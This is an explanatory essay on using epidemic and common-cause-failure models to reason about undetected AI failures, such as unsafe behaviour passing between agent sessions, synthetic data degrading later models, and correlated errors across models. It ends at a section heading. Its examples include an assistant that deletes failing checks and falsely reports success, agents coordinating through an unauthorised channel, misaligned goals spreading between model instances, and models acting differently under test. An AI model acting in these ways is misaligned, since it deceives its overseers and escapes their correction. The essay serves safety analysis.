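# Epidemic models for tracking undetected AI failures, and where the comparison with infection fails

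## Epidemic models with hidden cases, and the AI failures they might describe

An epidemic model is a set of equations that describes how an infection spreads through a population. The most widely used kind, the compartmental model, groups people by their state (still able to catch the disease, infectious, or recovered) and tracks only the number in each group. Researchers can use such models to reason about infections that nobody has recorded. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for instance, many people who passed on the virus had no symptoms at the time, so they had little reason to take a test.

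AI developers face a problem that looks similar. A system can behave unsafely in circumstances its developer never tested, and it may be in use in many places before anyone notices. Some researchers have started to describe this in epidemic terms, and a few also use the equations. Epidemiologists wrote those equations for germs and people, so how well they suit software depends on their assumptions.

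### The SIR model and the reproduction number

Working in Edinburgh, Kermack and McKendrick (1927), in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*, asked why an epidemic stops. Does it run out of people to infect, or can it die down while many are still healthy? The version of their theory in which all rates stay constant is now the standard SIR model, with compartments for the susceptible (S), the infectious (I) and the recovered (R). Huang and Morris (2025), in *Infectious Disease Modeling*, give it as three equations:

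dS/dt = −β S I / N

dI/dt = β S I / N − γ I

dR/dt = γ I

The left-hand sides are rates of change per day, and N is the total population, which stays fixed. The term β S I / N is the number of new infections per day. Each infectious person has β contacts a day that would infect a susceptible person, but only a fraction S/N of those contacts are with susceptible people. Newly infected people move from S to I. The term γ I is the number of people who recover each day.

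*Epidemiological models and COVID-19* explains both constants in plain terms. The transmission rate β combines how many people an infectious person meets per day with the chance that a meeting transmits the disease. The removal rate γ is 1 divided by the length of the illness, so an illness of five days gives γ = 0.2.

The reproduction number follows directly. An infectious person causes β new cases a day when everyone else is susceptible, and goes on doing so for 1/γ days, which makes β/γ new cases in all. Epidemiologists write this as R₀, the basic reproduction number. (The letter R unfortunately also labels the recovered compartment; from here on it means the reproduction number.) Later in an epidemic some contacts are with people who have already had the disease, and R falls to R₀ × S/N. The second equation then becomes

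dI/dt = γ I (R₀ S/N − 1)

and the sign of the bracket decides everything. Above zero, cases grow. Below zero, they shrink.

In a town of 10,000 with ten infectious people, β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2 per day give R₀ = 2. On the first day, the ten cause about four new cases and two of them recover, which leaves twelve. The number of infectious people at first doubles roughly every three and a half days. It stops growing when only 5,000 people are still susceptible, because each case then causes one more on average. About 1,500 people are infectious at that point, and they go on infecting others while the epidemic declines. When it ends, about 2,000 people have never caught the disease, which illustrates Kermack and McKendrick's finding that an epidemic ends before it has infected everyone who is susceptible.

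The same bracket gives the share of a population that must be immune to stop the disease from spreading. Cases cannot grow if S/N is below 1/R₀, so the immune share must exceed 1 − 1/R₀. That threshold is half for the town and 92 to 94% for measles, which has an R₀ usually estimated at 12 to 18.

That threshold assumes that recovery gives permanent immunity. If recovery gives no immunity, people become susceptible again immediately, and the model is called SIS. The disease then need not burn out. In the example town, it would settle at a level where half the population is infectious at any time, because new cases and recoveries balance only when S/N equals 1/R₀. The SIRS model falls between these two. *Dynamical intervention planning against COVID-19-like epidemics* describes it as a model in which recovered people can become susceptible again. If immunity in the town lasted fifty days on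 average, the disease would persist, settling at about 450 infectious people out of 10,000.

### Latent and undetected cases

Most infections take time before they can spread. The SEIR model adds a compartment E, usually called "exposed", for latent cases, meaning people who have caught the disease but cannot yet pass it on. They move into I at a rate σ. The extra stage slows early growth but leaves R₀ at β/γ. With an average latent period of four days, early cases in the example town double every seven and a half days instead of every three and a half.

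The latent period, which ends when a person becomes infectious, is easy to confuse with the incubation period, which ends when symptoms appear. (Huang and Morris introduce E as accounting for the incubation period, then define it by infectiousness.) Which period ends first matters a great deal for control. People with smallpox or SARS become infectious only after they fall ill, so watching for symptoms works well. People with COVID-19 become infectious about two days before symptoms appear, and by one estimate 44% of onward infections happen in that window. Some carriers never fall ill, such as Mary Mallon, a cook in New York who infected around 50 people with typhoid.

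Modellers handle such cases by splitting the infectious compartment. *Post-lockdown abatement of COVID-19 by fast periodic switching* describes SIDARTHE, a model developed for the outbreak in Lombardy in early 2020, which divides most infected people by whether they have symptoms and whether they have been diagnosed. All four combinations occur, because screening can find a person who feels well, and a person who is plainly ill may never see a doctor. Each group transmits the disease at its own rate.

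A related model in *Lack of practical identifiability may hamper reliable predictions in COVID-19 epidemic models* divides Italy's 60 million people into nine compartments. Newly infected people go through a latent stage and then become infectious but undetected, some with symptoms and some without. Once detected, they move into home isolation or hospital. The model also separates recovered people whose infections the authorities knew about from those whose infections they missed. Official Italian data covered only four of the nine compartments.

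Stripped down, the split needs just one new constant. Call the undetected infectious U, the detected D, and the detection rate δ:

dU/dt = σE − δU − γU

dD/dt = δU − γD

An undetected case leaves U when someone detects it or when the person recovers first. The share of cases detected, called the ascertainment, is therefore δ/(δ + γ). If tests detect 5% of undetected cases per day and 20% recover per day, surveillance records one case in five. Detection also lowers R if people isolate once they know they are infected. As *A Retrospective Analysis of the COVID-19 Pandemic Evolution in Italy* points out, this structure is attractive because it yields an estimate of undetected cases, which no data set contains. The accuracy of that estimate depends on the model's equations.

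### What the equations take for granted

Kermack and McKendrick compared their model with weekly plague deaths in Bombay from December 1905 to July 1906, and the calculated curve roughly followed the real one. This required assuming that plague in humans mirrored plague in rats, that all rats were equally susceptible and equally likely to be infected, and that the model's rates stayed constant throughout each rat's illness. They wrote that none of these assumptions was strictly true and warned readers not to deduce the values of the constants from the fit. A curve of the right shape is weak evidence for the mechanism assumed to produce it, and the same caution applies to a rising curve of AI incidents.

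Four assumptions matter most for the comparison with AI. The first is random mixing, the assumption that everybody is equally likely to meet everybody else. Huang and Morris count this among the main limitations of compartmental models, and network models replace it with a map of who is in contact with whom. Contact between AI systems isn't random either, since two systems are in contact if they share a message channel, folder or database, and mostly not otherwise.

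The equations also treat hosts, the units being counted, as independent. Each susceptible person runs a separate risk that depends only on how many people are infectious. Identical copies of software fit this assumption poorly, because whatever makes one copy fail is probably present in all the others.

Constant rates are another simplification, because in a real epidemic β and γ shift as people change their habits and governments change their policies. Modellers can let both vary over time, but then they have more to estimate from the same data. AI developers release new versions and revise their tests every few months, so the rates for AI failures are unlikely to stay constant for long.

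Finally, each host belongs to exactly one compartment, which requires a clear line between affected and unaffected. A laboratory test can usually show whether a host has a virus. An AI model that misbehaves in one conversation out of ten thousand, and only when the request has a particular wording, is much harder to classify.

*Sensitivity to model structure* adds that the basic SIR model assumes a closed population, which nobody enters or leaves, because an epidemic is over long before births and deaths make much difference. This assumption fits conversations with an AI system poorly, since they begin and end all day.

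### Hidden failures and the systems that have them

A hidden failure is unsafe behaviour that an AI system shows in some conditions and that nobody responsible for the system has yet identified. Suppose a coding assistant does well in every trial its developer runs, but when a user mentions that the software must pass its checks before a deadline, it sometimes deletes the checks that fail and reports that everything passes. The failure is hidden until somebody at the developer, or at a company using the assistant, works out that the assistant is doing this. A user who finds a check missing and blames a colleague has seen a symptom, but the failure remains hidden.

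Where such a failure is located depends on how AI systems are built. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, explains the main parts. A model consists of layers of simple connected units, and its weights are the strengths of the connections. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well. The finished weights are data, so anyone who has them can make an exact copy that runs on another machine. Anyone can download a copy of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it. A fine-tune is a model made by training an existing one further, for example on a large collection of radiological images. Its weights start out the same as the original's and change during the further training.

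People normally use a system, which combines one or more models with an interface, filters and tools. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses models such as GPT-5. Each use of a model starts a session, a single run with its own context. The context is all the input the model receives during that run, including its instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has opened and the results its tools have returned. Context can change what a model does without changing its weights. It normally disappears when the session ends, unless something saves it to a file or a memory that later sessions read.

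In many sessions, the AI now acts as an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can plan, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its environment with little or no human oversight. Its examples of such actions include creating files and delegating tasks to other agents. Both can put text from one session into another's context.

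### What counts as a host

Anyone applying S, I and R to a hidden failure must first decide what the letters count, and the things they could count behave quite differently.

| Host | What "affected" means | What would count as passing it on |
|---|---|---|
| A set of weights | Training has left the behaviour in the model | Another model learns it, for example by training on this one's outputs |
| A fine-tune | The behaviour came with the original weights, or the further training introduced it | Someone builds a further fine-tune on top of it |
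| A session | Something in the context has led the model into the behaviour | Another session reads this one's messages or files and carries on in the same way |
| A user | The person has adopted a harmful habit or false belief from the system | The person hands it on to other people |

In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Tencent treat the session as the unit that becomes infected. A session is susceptible when its context is clean, and exposed once it has received a fragment of another agent's unsafe work but has not yet acted on it or repeated it. An infected session acts on such material and can export more of it. A recovered session has returned to normal, or someone has quarantined or reset it. Only the context changes, not the weights, so two sessions of the same model can be in different states at the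 same time. Recovered sessions can become susceptible again, so the epidemic model is closer to SIRS than to SIR.

In the simplest case, their R₀ is the number of sessions to which an infected session passes material before it recovers or somebody stops it, multiplied by the chance that a recipient adopts the unsafe behaviour. This is equivalent to β/γ, with handovers between sessions replacing contacts between people. If an infected session reaches five others and 30% of them adopt the behaviour, R₀ is 1.5 and the behaviour spreads. If it reaches only three, R₀ is 0.9 and the behaviour dies out.

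Counting weights rather than sessions as hosts changes how much a company can learn from checking sessions. Suppose it runs a million sessions of one model, and each has a 1% chance of a certain failure. If the sessions are independent hosts, about 10,000 of them are affected, give or take a hundred or so, and a check of 300 random sessions has a 95% chance of including at least one. But if the failure is in the weights, and the 1% is the chance that training put it there, there is only one host. Either all million sessions carry the failure or none does, so the company learns little more from 300 checks than from one, unless it varies the conditions. The expected number of affected sessions is 10,000 in both cases. An R calculated across sessions would be meaningless in the second case, because no session passed the failure to another.

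Real failures can involve both. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that shared prompts and common model versions can make failures cluster, and they assume independence only as a baseline. A defect in the weights might also make every session more likely to pick up bad behaviour from its neighbours. In that case, the choice of host depends on which part of the process one wants to predict.

Researchers who have written about hidden failures, or about closely related problems, take four positions, mostly without addressing one another. The first is that unsafe behaviour passes from host to host like an infection, as Wu and colleagues propose for agent sessions. The second is that copies of a model share a defect because they share an origin, as in a common-source outbreak, where many people fall ill from the same meal without infecting one another. The third, more modest position uses health agencies'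 methods for finding and counting unseen cases, but not the equations of transmission. The fourth is that hidden failures change in response to detection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports this concern with its finding that models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

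## The case that unsafe behaviour spreads like an infection

Computer viruses have caused epidemics since the 1980s, when they spread on floppy disks. Researchers have modelled these outbreaks with epidemic equations since 1991, which has worked well for some outbreaks and poorly for others. Researchers now use similar equations to model how unsafe behaviour passes between running AI agents, and how machine-written text passes between AI models and their training data. A related argument, made without equations, is that an AI system can become unsafe after its release and that the change can then spread.

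### Computer viruses and worms

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM were among the first to apply epidemic models to computer viruses. Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues (2008), in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks*, give their 1991 model as a single equation, in which the hosts are computers:

dI/dt = β k I (1 − I/N) − δ I

Here, I is the number of infected computers out of N, and each computer can infect k others on average. The virus spreads from an infected computer to each of those others at a rate β, and people clean each infected computer at a rate δ. A cleaned computer can catch the virus again, so this is an SIS model, and its reproduction number is βk/δ.

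White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, explain that an infected computer returns to the healthy pool when somebody discovers the infection and cleans it up. Computers don't recover on their own, so the recovery rate δ is purely a detection rate, which makes the model closer to hidden AI failures than most disease models are. Suppose each computer has four links, the virus crosses each link at a rate of 0.05 per day, and an infection takes ten days to discover. The reproduction number is then 2, and infections level off at half of all computers. If people discover infections in four days instead, the reproduction number falls to 0.8 and the virus dies out.

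The IBM group could compare this with its own records of virus incidents among several hundred thousand PCs over six years. Thousands of viruses existed by 1995, but fewer than a tenth of them had appeared in a real incident. Kephart and White (1993), in *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence*, attribute this partly to the threshold, because many viruses were discovered faster than they could spread. Even the successful ones took months or years to become common. People mostly swapped disks and programs within small circles, and in a model with local exchange the number of infections can grow roughly linearly instead of doubling at regular intervals.

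The number of reported infections also depended on how many people were looking for them. In early 1992, news stories warned that a virus called Michelangelo would destroy data on 6 March, and people queued to buy antivirus software. Reports of viruses of all kinds reached record levels in the two weeks before that date. White and colleagues concluded that reports rose because more people were looking and found infections that had been there for days or weeks, not because the viruses had started spreading faster.

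The equations did especially well with Code Red, a worm (a program that spreads across a network by itself) that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001. Each infected server tried internet addresses at random. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, modelled the outbreak with

da/dt = K a (1 − a)

where a is the share of vulnerable servers already infected and K is the number of others that each infected server finds and infects per hour at the start. The equation has no recovery term, because they assumed that infected servers stayed infected. Its solution is the logistic curve, which rises exponentially and then levels off as targets run out. A value of K = 1.8 fitted the July data reasonably well. At that rate the number of infected servers at first doubles about every 23 minutes, and the worm had found most of its possible targets within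 a day. When it returned on 1 August, K was about 0.7. The code had not changed, so Staniford and colleagues inferred that slightly under 40% as many vulnerable servers remained. Repairs had slowed the worm without stopping it.

The equations fit well because the worm's target addresses were random. Any infected server was about equally likely to attack any other, which is the random mixing that the equations assume. An earlier version had a programming error that made all its copies work through the same lists of addresses, and it never infected many machines. Random scanning also meant that the number of probes reaching any one site was proportional to the number of infected servers in the world, so a single organisation's logs were enough to trace the whole outbreak, including the hidden cases.

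Worms that travel by e-mail don't mix like this. Such a worm sends itself to the addresses it finds on an infected computer, and it spreads further only if a recipient opens the attachment. In *Modeling and Simulation Study of the Propagation and Defense of Internet Email Worm*, Zou, Towsley and Gong (2007) argue that the standard equations are invalid here. They found that even refined versions, which allow some people to have more contacts than others, greatly overestimate the speed of spread, and they used simulation instead.

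*Email networks and the spread of computer viruses* (Newman, Forrest and Balthrop, 2002) mapped an email network from the address books on a large university computer system. Only about a quarter of the 16,881 active users had an address book, and only 23% of the links ran in both directions. A worm that every recipient opened would still have reached about 54% of users. Protecting users at random would have hardly reduced that figure, but protecting the 10% or so with the largest address books would have made large outbreaks almost impossible. In a network like this, the average number of contacts leaves out the information that matters most for control, which is who has the most contacts.

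The Kephart–White model can also put the threshold in the wrong place. Chakrabarti and colleagues proved, for a model that allows any pattern of links, that a virus dies out if β/δ is below 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the network. This eigenvalue is calculated from the full table of which computers are linked, and it is large when a few computers have very many links. Suppose one central computer is linked to a hundred others that have no further links. The average computer has about two links, so the Kephart–White model predicts that a virus dies out when β/δ is below about 0.5. But the largest eigenvalue is 10, so the true threshold is 0.1. An AI agent that coordinates a hundred others would be in the same position as the central computer, and agents that hand work to particular other agents have contacts more like e-mail than like random scanning.

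### Unsafe behaviour passing between agents

Wu and colleagues wanted to explain how a group of AI agents that usually behave well could go wrong together. They had in mind incidents such as the one in July 2026, when OpenAI agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board, although they do not claim to have reconstructed its cause. They distinguish inventing an unsafe strategy from copying one. An agent may almost never think of obtaining restricted answers instead of solving its task, yet go along with the idea when it inherits work in which another agent has already begun doing so. Their own tests of single handovers give this some support, because models did harm far more often after inheriting such work than on normal tasks.

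A first case therefore needs a different cause from later ones. Wu and colleagues call it an accidental mutation: a session starts to behave unsafely although it has received nothing unsafe from any other session. Such a session is a seed. If each decision has a probability p of producing a seed, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one seed in M decisions is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^M

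If each decision has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a seed, a million decisions produce ten seeds on average, and the probability P of at least one is 99.995%. A company that runs agents at this scale should expect seeds even if each agent is very reliable.

What happens next depends on R₀, which is the fan-out times the adoption probability. The fan-out is the number of sessions that an affected session passes material to. If a session passes material to two others an hour and remains affected for two hours, its fan-out is 4. With an adoption probability of 0.2, R₀ is 0.8. The seed then causes 0.8 further cases on average, those cause 0.64, and so on, for an average total of 1/(1 − 0.8), or five sessions including the seed. The behaviour can still spread when R₀ is below 1. If the seed reaches exactly four sessions, the chance that at least one adopts the behaviour is 59%.

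An adoption probability of 0.4 raises R₀ to 1.6, and the sum no longer converges. Each round of cases is on average 60% larger than the last, until the outbreak runs short of new sessions or somebody intervenes. If every affected session passes material to exactly four others, about 23% of seeds still lead to outbreaks that die out early by chance. But when a company expects ten seeds, the chance that every outbreak dies out early is about 0.05%.

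These figures show why Wu and colleagues think preventing first cases is only part of the solution. If developers halved the seed rate, the company would still expect five seeds and have only about a 2% chance of avoiding a large outbreak. If they instead halved the adoption probability, R₀ would fall back to 0.8, and the ten seeds would affect about fifty sessions in total. Stopping affected sessions after one hour instead of two would have the same effect on R₀, because it would halve the fan-out.

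Real systems often mix models that differ in how readily they adopt unsafe behaviour. For these, Wu and colleagues use a standard tool of epidemiology, the next-generation matrix. Each entry in the table is the average number of sessions of type b that one affected session of type a converts:

K_ba = (λ_ab / γ_a) × q_ab

Here λ_ab is the rate at which a session of type a passes material to sessions of type b, γ_a is the rate at which affected sessions of type a recover or are contained, and q_ab is the average probability of adoption. R₀ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which cases multiply per step in the long run.

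Suppose one model plans and another writes code. Each affected planning session converts an average of three coding sessions, each affected coding session converts an average of 0.5 planning sessions, and neither type converts sessions of its own type. The number of cases grows by a factor of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 every two steps, so R₀ is √1.5, about 1.22. A developer who tested either model only with copies of itself would find no spread, even though the two together could sustain an outbreak.

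The calculation of seeds depends on the assumption that decisions go wrong independently. In an extreme case, the million decisions might come in a thousand batches of a thousand, with a shared prompt making all the decisions in a batch go wrong or none. The expected number of seeds would still be ten, but the chance of any seed would drop to about 1%, and if one occurred, a thousand sessions might start misbehaving at once. Wu and colleagues also note that limited capacity, repeated contacts and checks on agents' actions can move the threshold for spread.

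They report no value of R₀ for any real system. To estimate it, researchers would have to record which sessions read one another's material, which of them then acted on it and passed it on, and how soon they stopped. Under the model, rare failures could plausibly cause a large outbreak, but the fan-outs and probabilities used here are illustrations.

### Contamination between models and training data

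Text from an AI session may become training data for later models after the session ends. One result is model collapse, in which models trained on machine-written text gradually lose quality and variety. Most studies follow a single line of models, each learning from the one before. In *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, Wang (2026) instead treats collapse as an epidemic that passes between training datasets and AI models, much as malaria passes between mosquitoes and people.

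A data collection counts as infected when it contains enough synthetic text to measurably harm the models that train on it. Infected models add synthetic text to data collections at a rate β_D, and infected collections affect models at a rate β_M. Data collections recover when someone filters out the synthetic text (γ_D), and models recover when developers retrain them on clean data (γ_M). Old collections and models also drop out of use, at rates μ_D and μ_M. Wang derives

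R₀ = √( β_D β_M / [(γ_D + μ_D)(γ_M + μ_M)] )

The square root appears for the same reason as in the example of the planning and coding models. A full cycle takes contamination from data to models and back, which multiplies it by R₀ squared. Wang prefers a version of the model in which recovery is temporary, since clean collections can become contaminated again. Temporary recovery does not change R₀, but it means contamination can return in waves after a clean-up.

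Three scenarios, with rates per month, give the following results:

| Quantity | Optimistic | Baseline | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination of data (β_D) | 0.201 | 0.216 | 0.231 |
| Filtering of data (γ_D) | 0.200 | 0.099 | 0.020 |
| Contamination of models (β_M) | 0.240 | 0.340 | 0.380 |
| Clean retraining of models (γ_M) | 0.150 | 0.060 | 0.020 |
| Resulting R₀ | 1.10 | 2.62 | 6.63 |

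All three are above 1, but Wang calls the calibration illustrative, and the inputs are rough. The rate β_D comes from six estimates of how much web text is AI-generated, and the last is a projection. The baseline γ_D comes from multiplying the accuracy of detectors, about 85%, by the share of platforms assumed to use them, about 12%. Nobody has measured how quickly contaminated data disappears from training collections.

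Wang also varied all six rates to see which most influenced R₀. The rate at which synthetic text is detected and removed, γ_D, had the most influence, accounting for about 32% of the variation in R₀, including its interactions with other rates. Doubling γ_D in the baseline scenario lowers R₀ from 2.62 to 1.93, and halving it raises R₀ to 3.43. (In an appendix, Wang mistakenly writes that halving it lowers R₀.) If the other rates stayed the same, γ_D would have to be about eight times its baseline value to bring R₀ down to 1.

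The ranking reflects the formula and the ranges Wang assumed for each parameter, as Wang acknowledges. β_D and β_M have equal weight in the formula, but they scored 28% and 20% because Wang let β_D vary over a wider range. Detection came first partly because its assumed range was also wide, from 0.02 to 0.25, a factor of more than twelve. The ranking is a good reason to measure the detection rate, but it doesn't show that detection matters most in practice.

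A simulation with 100 data collections and 50 models tested the assumption of even mixing. When most models were linked to most collections, the equations matched the simulation closely, with a score of about 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When a fifth of the models had ten times the influence of the others, the score fell to 0.29. E-mail worms exposed the same weakness, which matters here because a few widely used models may produce much of the synthetic text online.

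Wang then ran experiments with GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The first model trained on 2,000 samples of Wikipedia text. In each of seven further generations, a fresh copy of GPT-2 trained on a mixture of real text and synthetic text from the previous generation's model. The main measure was perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting real text it has not seen. Perplexity stayed at 33.5 when all the training text was real, but rose to 35.9 when half was synthetic, 38.6 when three quarters was, and 126.9 when all of it was. In the fully synthetic case, the share of distinct word pairs in the models' output, a measure of variety, also fell from 0.68 to 0.38. Experiments with Shakespeare's text showed the same pattern, with a steeper decline.

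This confirms that degradation accumulates when models learn only from other models, and that even a modest amount of real text greatly slows it. It is weaker evidence for an epidemic, because Wang did not count infected models, fit the equations to the results, or find a sharp threshold. Any theory of models training on their own output would predict the same decline.

A further 1,088 runs tested whether it matters if the synthetic text comes from several models or just one, a question more specific to the two-population model. With no real text, perplexity rose by 85.6 points when five models supplied the text and by 87.6 when one did, a borderline result. With half real text, the difference disappeared. The mixture of sources had little effect in these experiments, although it was the main reason for modelling a population instead of a single chain.

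The model also tracks a loss of quality, not unsafe intent. Writing duller or less accurate text does not make an AI model more likely to deceive its users or sabotage their work. Hidden failures could spread by the same route, since a property of one model's output can enter shared data and reach the weights of later models. But perplexity does not measure whether an unsafe behaviour would survive that route.

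### Misalignment that begins after release

Developers usually test a model for misalignment (goals that conflict with theirs) before releasing it. In May 2026, Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argued that such tests can miss an important danger. A model with largely harmless goals at release may, in rare circumstances, adopt dangerous ones later, and these may then spread to other instances of the model. The post describes this as the most plausible near-term route to "consistent adversarial misalignment", which roughly means AI systems that steadily work against their developers.

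Failures can be hard to catch in testing partly because they are rare. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 decisions, a test of 10,000 independent decisions has just under a 10% chance of catching it, while a million decisions in actual use produce about ten cases. Larger tests would help, but much less if the failure depends on circumstances that testers don't reproduce. Redwood Research gives the example of an AI that considers ambitious strategies only once it is working on a large task in the real world, with access to far more resources.

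In Redwood Research's scenario, a model may have little or nothing to hide when it is tested. The danger could therefore arise with less capable models than in the more familiar scenario, where a model acquires bad goals during training, hides them through most of its developer's tests and still acts on them afterwards. Once one instance has an ambitious long-term goal, it also has a reason to spread that goal to other instances, because they would then work towards the same end. In epidemic terms, the transmission rate would depend partly on how good the AI is at persuading or changing other instances, and it could rise with each new model. A virus doesn't choose its contacts in this way, and the standard equations with constant rates don't account for such behaviour.

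The post's main real example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a period often called itself MechaHitler on the social network X. Redwood Research treats this as a character trait that spread during use. But it does not trace the trait from one session to another, and a cause common to all the sessions could have produced the same pattern. The case shows that a system's behaviour can change after release, but it is weaker evidence that the change was contagious.

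Of the safety reports that Redwood Research reviewed from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Meta, only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos discussed this kind of spread. Anthropic reasoned that Mythos was not good enough at careful, stealthy planning to spread misalignment unnoticed. Redwood Research largely agreed and thought the danger quite unlikely with the models of the time, but expected this limitation to disappear soon. It asked companies to assess whether a model's motives stay stable throughout its use, instead of assuming that they do.

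Redwood Research thinks that, when capabilities keep rising, the absence of such spread in a company's earlier models is a weak argument that a slightly more capable model probably won't show it either. The simple formula from Wu and colleagues gives another reason to doubt that argument. The average outbreak is two sessions when R₀ is 0.5, five when it is 0.8 and ten when it is 0.9, all small enough for a large company to overlook. At 1.1, an outbreak can keep growing until it runs out of sessions to affect. With a fan-out of four, R₀ goes from 0.9 to 1.1 if the adoption probability rises only from 22.5% to 27.5%.

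## The case that copies share a defect and nothing spreads

A common-source outbreak can cover a whole country. If a factory ships a contaminated batch of salami, people fall ill in towns that have no contact with each other, and the cases stop once shops withdraw the product. The common source for copies of an AI model is their training, and any defect it leaves in the weights is in every copy from the first day. The number of sessions that go wrong then depends on how many people use the model and how often they trigger the defect.

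### Contaminated food and software releases

Outbreak investigators often start by plotting new cases by date. According to the CDC, the US public health agency, the shape of this curve gives a general idea of how the illness is spreading. After a single contaminated meal, cases rise quickly to a peak and then tail off, with most falling within one incubation period. If the contaminated food stays on sale, cases rise gradually and may level off, as salmonella cases from peanut butter did in the United States in late 2008. An illness that passes from person to person tends to produce a series of taller and taller peaks, one incubation period apart. Real curves rarely match any of these patterns exactly.

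A defective AI model that stays in use is most like the peanut butter. Suppose a company runs N sessions a day, a share r of them use the new version, and each of those has a probability q of triggering the defect. Then

new cases per day = N × r × q

If a company runs a million sessions a day and q = 1 in 1,000, moving 10% of sessions to the new version on Monday should produce about 100 cases that day. Raising the share to half on Tuesday should produce about 500, and moving all sessions on Wednesday about 1,000. The count then stays at about 1,000 a day until somebody changes the model. Exposure follows the rollout, so the daily count follows an S-shaped curve only if the rollout does.

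The SIR model's term for new infections, β S I / N, contains I, the number of people who are already infectious. The formula for the defective model does not include I, so a company can't prevent new cases by stopping existing ones. If it found and stopped every affected session on Thursday, it would still have about 1,000 new cases on Friday. The same effort would end a contagious outbreak if no new infections arrived from outside. Replacing the model, however, stops all new cases on the company's own servers at once, which no health agency can do with a virus. A single confirmed example is also more informative than a single infection, because it reveals something about every copy.

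### Failures with a common cause

Reliability engineers have studied shared defects since the 1970s, because they can make backup equipment useless. Suppose three AI systems check the same piece of work, and each misses a dangerous error 1% of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it once in a million cases (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). But if a tenth of each system's failures come from a defect that all three share, the defect alone makes them fail together once in a thousand cases (0.1 × 0.01). Adding a fourth system with the same defect would barely lower that rate.

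The calculation uses the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It splits the failure rate λ of each device into two parts:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The beta-factor model divides a component's failure rate into two parts, one for independent failures and one for shared failures. The shared fraction, β, is between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the transmission rate β in epidemic models. In their Norwegian University of Science and Technology lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen describe the model as perhaps the most commonly used approach across industries.

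They also apply it to faults that stay hidden until the next test. For two identical devices, either of which is enough to keep a plant safe, the average probability that both are out of action when needed is about

[(1 − β)λτ]² / 3 + βλτ / 2

where λ is now the rate of hidden faults and τ is the time between tests. The second term contains a half because a fault begins, on average, midway between two tests. If λτ is 0.02 and β is 0.1, independent faults contribute about 0.0001 and shared faults 0.001, nearly ten times as much. Testing twice as often would cut the independent part to a quarter but the shared part only to half. Even that assumes a perfect test that finds every fault. Tests of AI systems fall well short of this, and a defect that a test cannot reveal stays in place however often the developer repeats it.

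A checklist in the international safety standard IEC 61508 gives β values between 1% and 10% for sensors and similar equipment. Sessions that run the same weights are a more extreme case, because they share any failure that originates in the weights. Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause of such failures from the coupling factor, the common property that makes several items vulnerable to it. They list "same software" as a coupling factor. For an AI model, the root cause might be a flawed reward in training, and the coupling factor would be the weights.

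Engineers disagree about what counts as a common-cause failure. A definition proposed by Smith and Watson in 1980 explicitly excludes cascades, where one failure causes the next. It would therefore exclude the chains of agent sessions that Wu and colleagues describe.

The beta-factor model fits AI imperfectly because it assumes that a shared cause disables every device at once. Copies of an AI model receive different requests, so most of them behave normally at any moment even if they all have the defect. They are likely to fail together when they get the same or similar input, which happens whenever a developer uses one copy to check another's work.

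### Do different models fail together?

Engineers usually guard against shared defects through diversity, which for AI would mean using models from several developers. Researchers worried early on that the market might not supply enough diversity. In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed what they called algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They showed that firms can make worse hires overall when they all switch to one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than any firm's previous method. In 2022, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed that systems with shared components, such as training data, would tend to fail the same people. They later mapped which datasets, models and products depended on one another.

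Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how much language models' mistakes overlap. They took models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one run by the AI platform Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford University. For every pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

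| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, average over pairs | 42% | 60% |
| Expected from random wrong answers | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs that agreed more often than that | 100% | 97.5% |

Models from the same company agreed more, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. A shared architecture added nearly 8 points on Hugging Face. But accurate models also made similar mistakes even when they shared neither company nor architecture. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so a buyer who chose them for diversity would have gained almost none. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

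These figures probably overstate how much of the agreement comes from shared defects. Random guessing is too low a baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract independent test-takers too. Leaderboards can also contain questions with a wrong answer key, where two good models would both give the right answer and be marked wrong. This might explain part of the link between agreement and accuracy. The figures also don't show why models overlap. The models may have learned from the same web pages, or one may have learned from another's output, which would be a form of transmission.

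Whatever its cause, the overlap weakens the common practice of testing one model by having another grade its answers. Kim and colleagues found that each grading model overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistakes. The effect was often especially strong for models from the same company. A failure that the grader shares would therefore tend to stay hidden, even in a very large test.

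They also simulated a job market with real résumés. Each firm ranked applicants for the same job and interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If all 20 used the same language model, 75% would get none. When each firm used a model picked at random, about 20% got none. Some of those people may have been unsuitable for the job, so shared error may not account for the whole difference between 0.3% and 20%. The result for mixed models falls between those for full independence and full monoculture, and a realistic β for different AI models probably does too.

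### Finding a fixed stock of faults

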